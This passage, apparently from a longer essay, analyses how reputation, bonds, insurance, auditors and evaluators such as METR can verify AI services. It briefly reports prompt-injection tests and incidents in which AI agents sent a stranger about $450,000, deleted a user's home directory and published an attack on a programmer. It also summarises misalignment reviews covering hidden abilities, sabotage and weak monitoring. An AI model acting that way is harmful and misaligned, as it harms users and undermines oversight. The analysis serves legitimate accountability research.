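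Arbel and colleagues distinguish between thin and thick identity. Thin identity links each action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another according to their goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one. They think thin identity will not be enough once agents make many decisions that no person reviews.

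Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with an "A-corp", a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. Every official action would need the company's digital certificate, so it could be traced to the owners. They expect thick identity to follow because an A-corp would own the computing power its AI managers need. Those managers would have reason to share control only with AI systems with the same goals, and badly organised A-corps would run out of money.

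The certificate is the more convincing part of the proposal, because it extends the way companies already authorise payments and contracts. The argument for thick identity depends on AI managers that aim to keep resources and can identify other systems that share their goals. If people struggle to verify an AI system's goals, other AI systems may struggle too.

A-corps could carry a reputation, but an owner who could abandon one and found another could escape a bad reputation, like someone with a free pseudonym. A registry could prevent this by showing customers every A-corp the owner has had. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, finds a similar need for lasting identity in a model of AI agents that bargain over prices. In the model, an excessive offer damages future trade only if the buyer can trace it to the seller, and sellers are more restrained when their identities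 are more likely to last.

Ordinary firms already meet most of these requirements. They outlast the models they use, own assets and can be sued. If customers who catch a firm cheating on one product will abandon the rest, a firm with ten AI products that each earn a $10 premium has $1,900 at stake in each. But customers may not react so strongly, and a large firm can survive a lot of bad work in a minor product. Customers may also blame the firm that sold them the service when the model's developer was at fault. It is probably best to judge firms by their conduct over many years and to keep separate test results for each version.

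### Faults that customers never see

All of this assumes that customers eventually notice bad work. In Shapiro's 1980 analysis, the premium must be inversely proportional to the chance that they do. In the example of the $2 report with a $48 check, a premium of $2.40 was enough when customers always noticed a missing check. If they notice one in ten, the premium must be $24. If they notice one in a hundred, it must be $240, and a report that costs $50 to produce sells for $290. A buyer who could check a report for $80 would then do much better to check it than to pay for the supplier's reputation.

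This makes reputation weakest for credence goods. It can still help somewhat when customers can partly judge a product after using it. In the model in *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983), firms with better products end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and more come on a friend's recommendation. But customers reward what they can see, so a supplier of strategy memos might build an excellent reputation on clear writing and quick delivery and gain nothing from giving better advice.

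Delay has a similar effect. If customers took three years to discover a bad memo, the supplier's $190 would be worth about six cents when it decided whether to cheat, at a weekly discount of 5%. A firm that discounted the future by 5% a year would still count most of the loss, but its customers would still have to work out whether a bad result came from bad advice or bad luck.

Publishing the results of spot audits can expose some hidden faults. Suppose a supplier saves $10 by skipping the checks on a report, and an audit always reveals this. If getting caught would lose the supplier $190 of future business, auditing just over 5% of reports is enough to deter it, even without a fine. If the supplier could return under a new name after four weeks and lose only $35, the auditor would have to examine about 29%. An audit of a strategy memo could confirm only that the supplier had carried out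 the checks it promised.

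## Bonds, escrow and insurance

A new supplier has no reputation to lose, and an established one may value its future business less than the gain from cheating today. Either can put money at stake immediately by posting a bond, which it forfeits if somebody proves misconduct. Because the two sides agree on the loss in advance, they can make it large enough that occasional checks are enough to deter cheating.

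### How large a bond has to be

Suppose a supplier of AI-written reports can gain g by secretly selling a client's confidential data, and keeps the gain even if the client finds out. The client audits a share a of the reports, and an audit detects the cheating with probability d. The supplier then loses its bond B with probability a × d, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

B ≥ g ÷ (a × d).

If g is $1,000, the client audits 5% of reports and audits detect 80% of cheating, the bond must be at least $25,000. The minimum would be $24,000 if the supplier also had to give back the $1,000, as in the condition for spot audits.

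An honest supplier gets its bond back, so the bond costs only what the money could have earned elsewhere. At an 8% annual return, tying up $25,000 costs $2,000 a year. More audits allow a smaller bond. The figures in the table are based on 500 reports a year and $20 per audit.

| Share audited | Bond needed | Yearly cost of capital | Yearly cost of audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $125,000 | $10,000 | $100 | $10,100 |
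| 5% | $25,000 | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 10% | $12,500 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 20% | $6,250 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 100% | $1,250 | $100 | $10,000 | $10,100 |

The cheapest choice is to audit 10%, so the bond replaces 450 of the 500 checks.

These figures are for a supplier that cheats on one report at a time. If it cheats on 50 before the client audits any of them, it gains $50,000. At a 5% audit rate it has an 87% chance of getting caught, but it can lose its $25,000 bond only once. Deterring this would take a bond of about $57,500. An AI system can produce 50 reports in minutes, so the bond has to be sized for all the cheating the supplier could do before the next audit.

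Large bonds also make mistaken findings expensive. If audits wrongly condemn 1% of honest reports, a supplier that goes through 25 audits a year has a 22% chance of losing its bond. The expected loss is about $5,600, far more than the cost of the capital. It would therefore be worth paying for a second review before anyone forfeits a bond.

If audits never detect the cheating, no bond is large enough. If they detect 1% of it, the bond in the first example rises to $2 million. A bond is therefore a poor guarantee that a strategy memo contains good advice.

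### Who holds the money and who judges

Several familiar arrangements work like bonds but differ in who holds the money, who has to prove what, and who receives the payment.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Who has to show what | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The buyer or a third party | The buyer shows a breach | The buyer |
| Escrow | A third party, who holds the buyer's payment | The seller shows that the work is done | The seller, or the buyer as a refund |
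| Staking | A program on a blockchain | An evaluator reports a breach | The victim, the marketplace or nobody |
| Warranty | The seller | The buyer shows a fault | The buyer |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The injured party shows that the insured is liable | The injured party |

A buyer who holds a $25,000 deposit and also decides whether there was a breach can keep the money by finding one. Under a warranty, the seller may have spent the money by the time the buyer complains. A neutral holder avoids both problems but charges a fee.

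Escrow saves less checking than bonds or insurance. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed blockchain standard under which a client pays for a task in advance, an AI agent submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the payment or refund it. The evaluator has to assess every task unless the program pays automatically when the client doesn't object in time. The agent also risks losing only the price of the job, so escrow on a $50 report would not deter a $1,000 theft.

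Paying the whole bond to the victim can also tempt clients to provoke or fake a breach. A client who loses $1,000 and receives $25,000 ends up $24,000 ahead. The client could instead receive enough to cover the loss and the effort of proving it, with the rest going to a charity.

### Promises that a program can check

When an AI agent damages a customer's files or sends money to the wrong person, the customer often has to rely on the provider's goodwill for compensation. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limited liability to twelve months of fees, with exceptions. The provider may also hold the only records of what happened. Hua and colleagues propose a scheme that automatically pays claims for such losses.

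1. The provider writes each promise as a rule that a program can check, such as "the assistant will send email only to addresses on this list". It deposits a reserve and sets a payout for each proven violation.
2. Software records the agent's tool calls, which are its requests to other programs, along with any permission the user gave. It regularly publishes a digital fingerprint of the record, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record later.
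3. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a small bond.
4. The provider has three days to give the record to an independent verifier, whose program applies the rule.
5. If the program finds a violation, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If it finds none, the provider keeps the user's bond.

The provider also loses if it supplies no record, or one that doesn't match the fingerprint, so it gains nothing if the evidence goes missing. The verifier took about 0.3 seconds to check 10,000 records, and blockchain fees came to less than a cent per session.

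Hua and colleagues tested the rules on 709 runs in which AI agents had broken a policy. The rules caught at least one violation in 63.6% of these runs. They missed many of the rest because the agent had asked for permission in ordinary conversation, which a simple rule cannot interpret. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record such information in a fixed format, detection rose to 79.8%.

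| Test | Runs with a violation | Detected, ordinary records | Detected, structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attackers plant instructions for the agent | 427 | 93% | Not retested |
| τ³-bench: airline and retail customer service | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench: office tasks | 8 | 3 runs | 3 runs |

The overall figure depends heavily on AgentDojo, which makes up most of the runs and counts at its original rate. The researchers could write rules with that test's specific attack goals in mind. One rule forbade messages containing a particular phishing link, which a real provider would not know in advance. The 60% for customer service is probably a better guide to everyday work, although it relies on three language models to judge which runs broke a policy. Their majority verdict matched the human reviewers' in 27 of 30 sampled runs.

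Users also have to notice the problem and file a claim. If half of them do, and the rules catch 60% of violations, the payout must be at least 3.3 times what the provider gains from a violation.

The rules raised false alarms in 7.4% of runs without a violation. In one case, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the request, but the address wasn't on the approved list. With a payout of $1,000, a user who filed a claim after every honest session would win an average of $74 per claim. The user's bond would have to be about $80 to make this unprofitable, and larger if users could predict which sessions would trigger a false alarm.

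Users could also trick an agent into breaking a promise. Hua and colleagues would still have these users paid, because an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to talk it out of them. This gives outsiders a reason to look for weaknesses, much like a bug bounty. But a provider that knew of a weakness could exploit it in its own sessions and drain the reserve before real customers made their claims.

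Hua and colleagues examined nine reported incidents to see what such rules can and cannot express. In one, an agent sent a stranger cryptocurrency worth about $450,000 after a request for about $320. A payment cap would have caught the error. In another, an agent ran a command that deleted a user's home directory. A rule could have required the user to approve that exact command, but it could not have identified which files the command would delete. In a third, a programmer rejected an agent's code and the agent published an article attacking the programmer, but no rule in the scheme can determine whether an article is defamatory.

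The records must also be accurate when the software makes them. The scheme assumes that agents cannot tamper with that software.

### Stakes and honest effort

A stake can keep an agent honest when its reputation alone would not. In the earlier example from Gatta and colleagues' model, clients entrusted an agent with $2,000 a period. Honest work was worth $1,200 to the agent, and stealing was worth $1,250. Suppose the agent must stake 10% of the amount entrusted, or $200, and tying up this money costs 3% a period, or $6. Honest work is then worth $1,140 and stealing only $1,050.

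The stake also gives the agent less reason to attract clients by improving its service, because an extra $1,000 of business now brings it $57 a period in fees instead of $60. Gatta and colleagues prove that among agents that never steal, a larger stake can reduce the effort they put into quality and never raises it. They recommend using the smallest stake that prevents theft, and suggest paying interest on it to reduce the cost to honest agents.

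The result depends on the model's assumption that the agent forfeits its stake only for stealing. If the agent could also lose the stake for poor work that an audit exposed, a larger stake might well increase effort.

### Insurers as monitors

Bonds tie up a lot of money because each supplier has to cover its own worst case. An insurer can use the same capital to back many suppliers, as long as they don't all cause losses at once. Suppose it covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $5,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the yearly total will usually be within about $50,000 of the $500,000 average. But suppose all the firms use the same AI model, and one faulty update would affect them all. The average is still $500,000, but the insurer could owe $50 million in a single year. It would then have to hold far more capital, limit its payouts or refuse to cover the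 risk.

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, which are less useful when an AI model changes every few months. Catalini and colleagues argue that traditional insurers cannot price AI risk well without data from inside the systems. Firms that run AI agents can see errors and near misses as they happen.

An insurer also faces moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay. A firm whose insurance covers 80% of its losses for a fixed premium bears only a fifth of them, which is too little to justify spending $20 on the check in the earlier example. The insurer could cover a smaller share of each loss, or offer a lower premium to firms that check.

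A lower premium encourages care only if the insurer can observe that care. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that this is easier when care means installing a safety device than when it depends on how people behave. Similarly, an insurer can confirm that a firm bought a review tool much more easily than it can tell whether reviewers read closely.

### Capital without inspection

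Buying more insurance could make a firm's guarantee more convincing by putting more money behind it. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) finds that this benefit depends on whether the insurer inspects the firm. The paper models professional firms whose AI-assisted reports all look equally good but whose staff differ in how well they catch AI mistakes.

Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in 10% of jobs, and careful firms catch 80% of these mistakes while careless firms catch 20%. A firm that promises to pay $1,000 for each mistake it misses expects to pay $20 per job if it is careful and $80 if it is careless. Some clients will pay between $20 and $80 extra per job for this promise. Only careful firms gain by offering it at that price, so these clients can tell from the promise which firms are careful.

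Suppose an insurer takes over 90% of the promised payments for the same premium from both firms. The promise then costs the careless firm only $6 more than the careful one, down from $60. With the insurer's backing, both firms can promise $10,000 instead of $1,000, but this only brings the difference back to $60, so the larger promise makes them no easier to tell apart. If the insurer instead inspects both firms and charges each a fair premium, the $10,000 promise costs the careful firm $200 per job and the careless one $800.

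Bauer proves a general version of this result. Leaving aside the insurer's markup, the range of jobs over which a single promise can separate the firms is proportional to

W + q × K,

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's capacity and q is the chance that an inspection reveals how good the firm is. If q is zero, K adds nothing to the range. It may shift the range towards larger jobs, because an insurer that charges the whole profession one rate makes careful firms subsidise careless ones.

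Inspection can also make the guarantee unnecessary. If clients learn what the insurer found, for example through published ratings, they can choose the careful firm without one. Bauer's numerical examples are illustrative, but the theory can be tested. It predicts that if insurers stopped covering AI mistakes, clients would find it harder to tell firms apart, mainly where insurers had been inspecting them.

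### What insurers covered in 2026

American insurers have been removing AI from ordinary policies. According to Bauer, the first exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to others, date from January 2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. No state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover.

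According to Bauer, some insurers, by contrast, introduced specialised AI liability policies in 2025 and 2026, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars per organisation. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that certain insurers in Britain are replacing implied AI cover with explicit wording.

Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply evidence that insurers can use to price AI risk, thinks exclusions are spreading faster than new cover. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) also reports that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is typical, insurers cannot simply reuse their cyber insurance questionnaires. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem, but the other reports also describe spreading exclusions.

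Exclusions could lead firms that can pay for their own mistakes to check more, since they now bear the whole loss. If a firm has little money, the exclusion mainly hurts the people the firm injures. It may also be hard to decide whether an exclusion applies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage because companies now use AI for everyday work such as drafting marketing materials and screening job applicants. If an employee rewrites an AI draft and the result defames somebody, the company and its insurer could reasonably disagree about whether AI caused the loss.

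### Selling the guarantee with the work

Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies that face real liability to sell "liability-as-a-service", in which the customer buys an insured result and the seller pays if it is wrong. They recommend charging for each task, with a higher premium for work that is harder to verify, because a flat subscription would let customers run any number of risky tasks at the seller's expense.

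Customers can infer something about quality from the price of a guarantee. Suppose a report costs $2 to generate and the seller promises to pay $1,000 if it contains a serious fault. A seller with a 2% error rate has to charge at least $22 to break even, while one with a 1% error rate can charge $12. But if customers can prove only one fault in ten, these prices fall to $4 and $3. A low price may therefore mean only that customers seldom find and prove faults.

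In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, launched an early example of an insured AI voice agent. Its partner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, certified the agent after simulated attacks, which gave insurers evidence about the risk. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to form such partnerships or insure their own agents. A company that insures its own agents has the best data on the risk, but it also controls the records that a customer needs to make a claim.

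They also predict that the best human checkers will gather in a few firms, called "underwriters of record", that are rich enough to guarantee the results. That would put scarce expertise where mistakes cost most. But it could leave smaller customers with unguaranteed work, and it would concentrate the losses if several of these firms relied on the same model.

### When the harm exceeds what anyone owns

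A party that cannot pay what it owes is called "judgment proof", because a court's judgment cannot take more than the party owns. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

Suppose a firm could spend $500 to cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution would prevent $1,000 of expected harm, but the firm has only $30,000 to lose, so it would save itself only $300 and would not take it. A bond cannot solve this, because the firm can't post more than it can raise. Similarly, an AI company worth $1 billion that could cause $100 billion of damage has reason to count only 1% of the harm.

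Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, is a common proposal for AI. The court doesn't have to judge how carefully the firm worked, but the firm still can't pay more than it has. Shavell shows that a negligence rule, under which careful firms owe nothing, can work better when assets are limited. In the example, a firm that skips the precaution expects to pay 2% of $30,000, or $600. Taking the precaution costs $500 and frees the firm from liability, so the firm takes it. However, the court then has to establish whether the firm was careful, which may be difficult when an AI system did the work.

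Compulsory insurance makes firms pay for harm beyond their own assets. Few would buy enough voluntarily, because 70% of the premium for full cover in Shavell's example pays for losses the firm would never have borne. If the insurer can check whether the firm took a $500 precaution, it can lower the premium from $2,000 to $1,000, so the firm gains by taking it. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and full cover removes even the $300 expected saving that the precaution offered the firm when it was uninsured. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same conclusion and adds that such requirements may undesirably shut out firms with few assets. A small AI developer might be unable to afford cover even if its product did more good than harm.

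Governments can add a public backstop for very large losses, as the US did for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them contribute to a shared fund. The law caps their total liability and leaves Congress to decide how to cover the rest. A similar fund for AI developers would give each a reason to care about the others' safety. But a government that promises to pay above a cap also relieves developers of part of the risk, unless it charges them for the promise and inspects their work.

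Lawmakers could also let victims claim against a company's shareholders or lenders, who would then have reason to monitor it. All of these remedies work only if someone survives with enough money to pay and a court can make them pay. If a disaster would bankrupt the insurers too, the money at stake will always be too small to cover the harm, so the only useful check is one made before the system runs.

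## Intermediaries: auditors, certifiers and licensed verifiers

Few of the people a faulty AI system could harm can inspect it before it runs. An intermediary can inspect it once for everyone who relies on it, which may save a great deal of work, but those people then need a reason to believe the intermediary.

### One check for many users

If n users each make a check that costs c, they spend n × c in total. An intermediary makes the same check for c, plus D, the cost of keeping the intermediary honest. The arrangement saves money as long as

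c + D < n × c.

If 1,000 hospitals are considering the same AI system and a proper evaluation costs $20,000, they would spend $20 million evaluating it separately. One evaluator could do the work for all of them for $20,000. Even if making sure the evaluator was honest cost another $1 million, the hospitals would save almost $19 million.

Douglas Diamond used this comparison to explain why banks exist in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (1984). Savers who lent directly to a business would each have to monitor it, so they leave the monitoring to a bank. But the bank could lie about how many borrowers had repaid. Diamond's solution is for the bank to promise savers a fixed payment and suffer a penalty, such as bankruptcy, if it pays less. A bank with a single loan would often suffer this penalty through bad luck. A bank with 10,000 independent loans, each with a 10% chance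 of default, will almost always lose between 9% and 11% of them, so an honest bank can nearly always keep its promise. Savers only need to check that they were paid, and D per loan becomes very small.

Relying on an intermediary works less well for AI evaluation than for bank lending. A bank's loans have to be largely independent for the arrangement to work, but 10,000 certificates for products built on one model could all be wrong together. Savers also know whether the bank has paid them, while a hospital may never learn that an evaluator missed a problem.

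Relying on one evaluator also gives up the protection of having many people look. If ten hospitals each had an independent 60% chance of finding a serious fault and shared their findings, the chance of all ten missing it would be about 0.01%. A single evaluator who finds 90% of such faults has a 10% chance of missing it, which would leave every hospital with the fault. In practice the hospitals would tend to overlook the same things, so the difference would be smaller. Hiring a second evaluator who works differently would recover some of the protection at little cost per hospital.

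### A judge who keeps the records

An intermediary can also check people's records instead of their work. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how this could have worked at the medieval fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant towns traded with people they might never meet again. In the model, a private judge called the law merchant keeps a list of traders who owe damages. Before a deal, each trader pays a small fee to ask whether the other is on the list. A trader who asked and was then cheated can bring a complaint. The judge awards damages but cannot force anyone to pay, and adds those who refuse to the list.

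In an illustrative version, an honest deal earns each trader $10. A trader who cheats gets $25, and the victim loses $20. Asking the judge costs $1, a complaint costs $5 and damages are $30. A trader who cheats and pays the damages loses $5 on the deal instead of earning $10. One who refuses to pay keeps the $25, but nobody on the fair circuit will deal with them again. At one deal a week and the 5% weekly discount used for the report supplier, those future deals are worth $171, so paying the $30 is better. Victims have reason to complain because the damages exceed the cost of complaining.

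The system in the model would break down if traders could complain without having asked beforehand. When the system works, nobody is on the list, so each trader would be tempted to skip the question and save the $1. But if traders stopped asking, a cheat could ignore the judge and carry on trading. Letting traders complain only if they asked first gives them a reason to keep paying. The inspectors in spot audits who found nothing were similarly tempted to stop looking.

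Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who demands bribes from honest traders by threatening them with a bad report. The judge has reason to stay honest if the fees from future business are worth more than the bribes.

Edwards and Ogilvie, who also criticized Greif's account of the Maghribi traders, disputed this history in 2012, arguing that public authorities ran the courts at the Champagne fairs and used force to back their decisions. The model still explains why a central record saves so much effort. With 1,000 traders, each needs to ask only one judge instead of tracking the conduct of 999 others.

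A similar registry could list AI service providers that had failed to compensate customers for proven harm. Customers would have less to filter than on ERC-8004, where almost anyone can post a review. But somebody would still have to prove that the provider was at fault, which is hard for a product such as a strategy memo.

### Who checks the checker?

In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, the sociologist Susan Shapiro (1987) called auditors, regulators and similar bodies "guardians of trust". She pointed out that guardians are agents too. They know things the public does not, and they can be lazy, mistaken or corrupt. If people add a second guardian to watch the first, they then have to trust the second.

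Extra levels of auditing need not add many checks, because each level can sample the work of the level below. If an auditor carries out 1,000 audits, a second body might repeat 50 of them and a third might repeat five of those. The two extra levels add only 5.5% to the number of audits.

Making the penalties large enough is harder. Suppose a real audit costs the auditor $100,000 and an empty one costs $10,000, so skipping the work saves $90,000. If a second body repeats 5% of audits and always detects an empty one, the auditor must stand to lose at least $1.8 million to be deterred. Losing its licence might cost a large firm that much, but a small evaluator would need to have other money at stake.

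There is some evidence from financial auditing that inspecting the auditors helps. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Some countries refused to let it inspect auditors on their territory. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported weaknesses in its controls. This is consistent with inspection making auditors more willing to deliver bad news, though auditors in the two groups of countries may have differed in other ways.

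### Auditors in Gujarat

Auditors have less reason to report bad news when the companies they audit choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. A plant that disliked its auditor's readings could hire a different auditor the following year.

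The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left about half of them under the usual system. For the rest, they changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the readings.
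- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the independent technicians found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives explain the improvement better than differences in skill do.

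The plants with reformed audits also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, mostly because the worst polluters improved. Honest reports could have had no effect if the regulator had ignored them, but Gujarat's regulator was known to punish extreme violations.

The researchers tested the changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. For instance, paying auditors centrally might have achieved little if plants could still choose them. The experiment also concerned a quantity that a second technician could measure again within weeks, but nobody can check whether an AI company's safety plan is adequate by repeating a measurement.

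### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, which saves thousands of investors from studying each borrower themselves. At first the agencies sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, partly because investors could easily copy a rating someone else had bought.

Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. The gap gave Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) an unusually good test in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds more favourably, on average, than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match. The increase was concentrated among bonds likely to bring in larger fees and bonds with weaker credit, where the agency had the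 most to gain from being generous.

Competition can make this worse. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from the two established agencies became more generous and predicted defaults less well, according to Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). Issuers can put more pressure on each agency when they have more to choose from.

Reputation was also too weak to prevent large errors before the 2008 financial crisis. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans divided into safer and riskier slices. A leading agency often made the top-rated slice larger than its own main model supported. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. The agency may have had honest reasons for some adjustments, but Griffin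 and Tang could not explain them by the usual determinants of credit risk.

These results concern ratings that investors could eventually compare with defaults. The conflict would probably do more damage where nobody learns whether the verdict was right.

### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits for the companies that build the most capable AI. Auditors would verify each company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm there before any customer uses it.

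The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Bodkin and colleagues describe the scale as running from limited to very high assurance.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
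| AAL-3 | More still, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

From AAL-2 upwards, an audit would last months and include interviews with staff. Depending on the level, auditors might also need access to a model's internals, details of its training, and the company's records of how it allocates computing power and makes safety decisions. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. A summary would reduce the auditors' reading, but they would then have another AI output to check.

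Because a company can change a model within days, each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions no longer held. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. They recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, and say it is urgent to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate or insure AI companies, so they know the work but also have an interest in the demand for audits.

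The existing standards are much narrower. Bodkin and colleagues explain that certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which both Anthropic and OpenAI hold, confirms that a company has processes for managing AI. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for their independence, access and openness, but doesn't require access to a company's code or the people who wrote it. A customer who sees only a certificate could easily assume it covers more.

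### METR's review of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have kept strong abilities hidden and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described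 the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their methods would have revealed a higher risk.

They could also see examples that the public version left out, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This shows a clear benefit of an intermediary, since only a reader with access to both versions could have noticed the difference.

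A verdict that depends on a model's limited abilities becomes less useful with each new model. The report focused on Mythos 5 and an unnamed second model. The review came out on 20 October, seven weeks after METR (2026) published an evaluation of the newer Mythos 5.1.

Similar reviews earlier in the year had also accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but it relied partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It found that a staff survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak.

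In November, METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-defined tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

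This study also found that public and private claims differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

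### Access and the right to publish

METR's access and publication terms varied from one engagement to the next. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

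| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 (September) | Anthropic's test scores and answers to questions, one interview, ten working days with the model | Could review and edit the text |
| Review of the misalignment case (October) | The internal version of the Risk Report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
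| Study of AI-assisted research (November) | Interviews and internal data over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, and did |
| Embedded team (announced in October) | Tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's own risk team | Can require some redactions |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but the public could not examine the redacted evidence.

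Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Cotra, who has worked on an investigation for METR, sees this as the way to expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies. It would be a good way to check the evaluators, but it is hardest to apply where intermediaries are most useful. If Anthropic could publish everything, other experts could check its claims directly and would need METR less.

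Cotra also doubts that companies make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. An accountant can check whether a company has $10 million in the bank, but experts have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to spend more of their time producing new evidence.

### Is METR independent enough?

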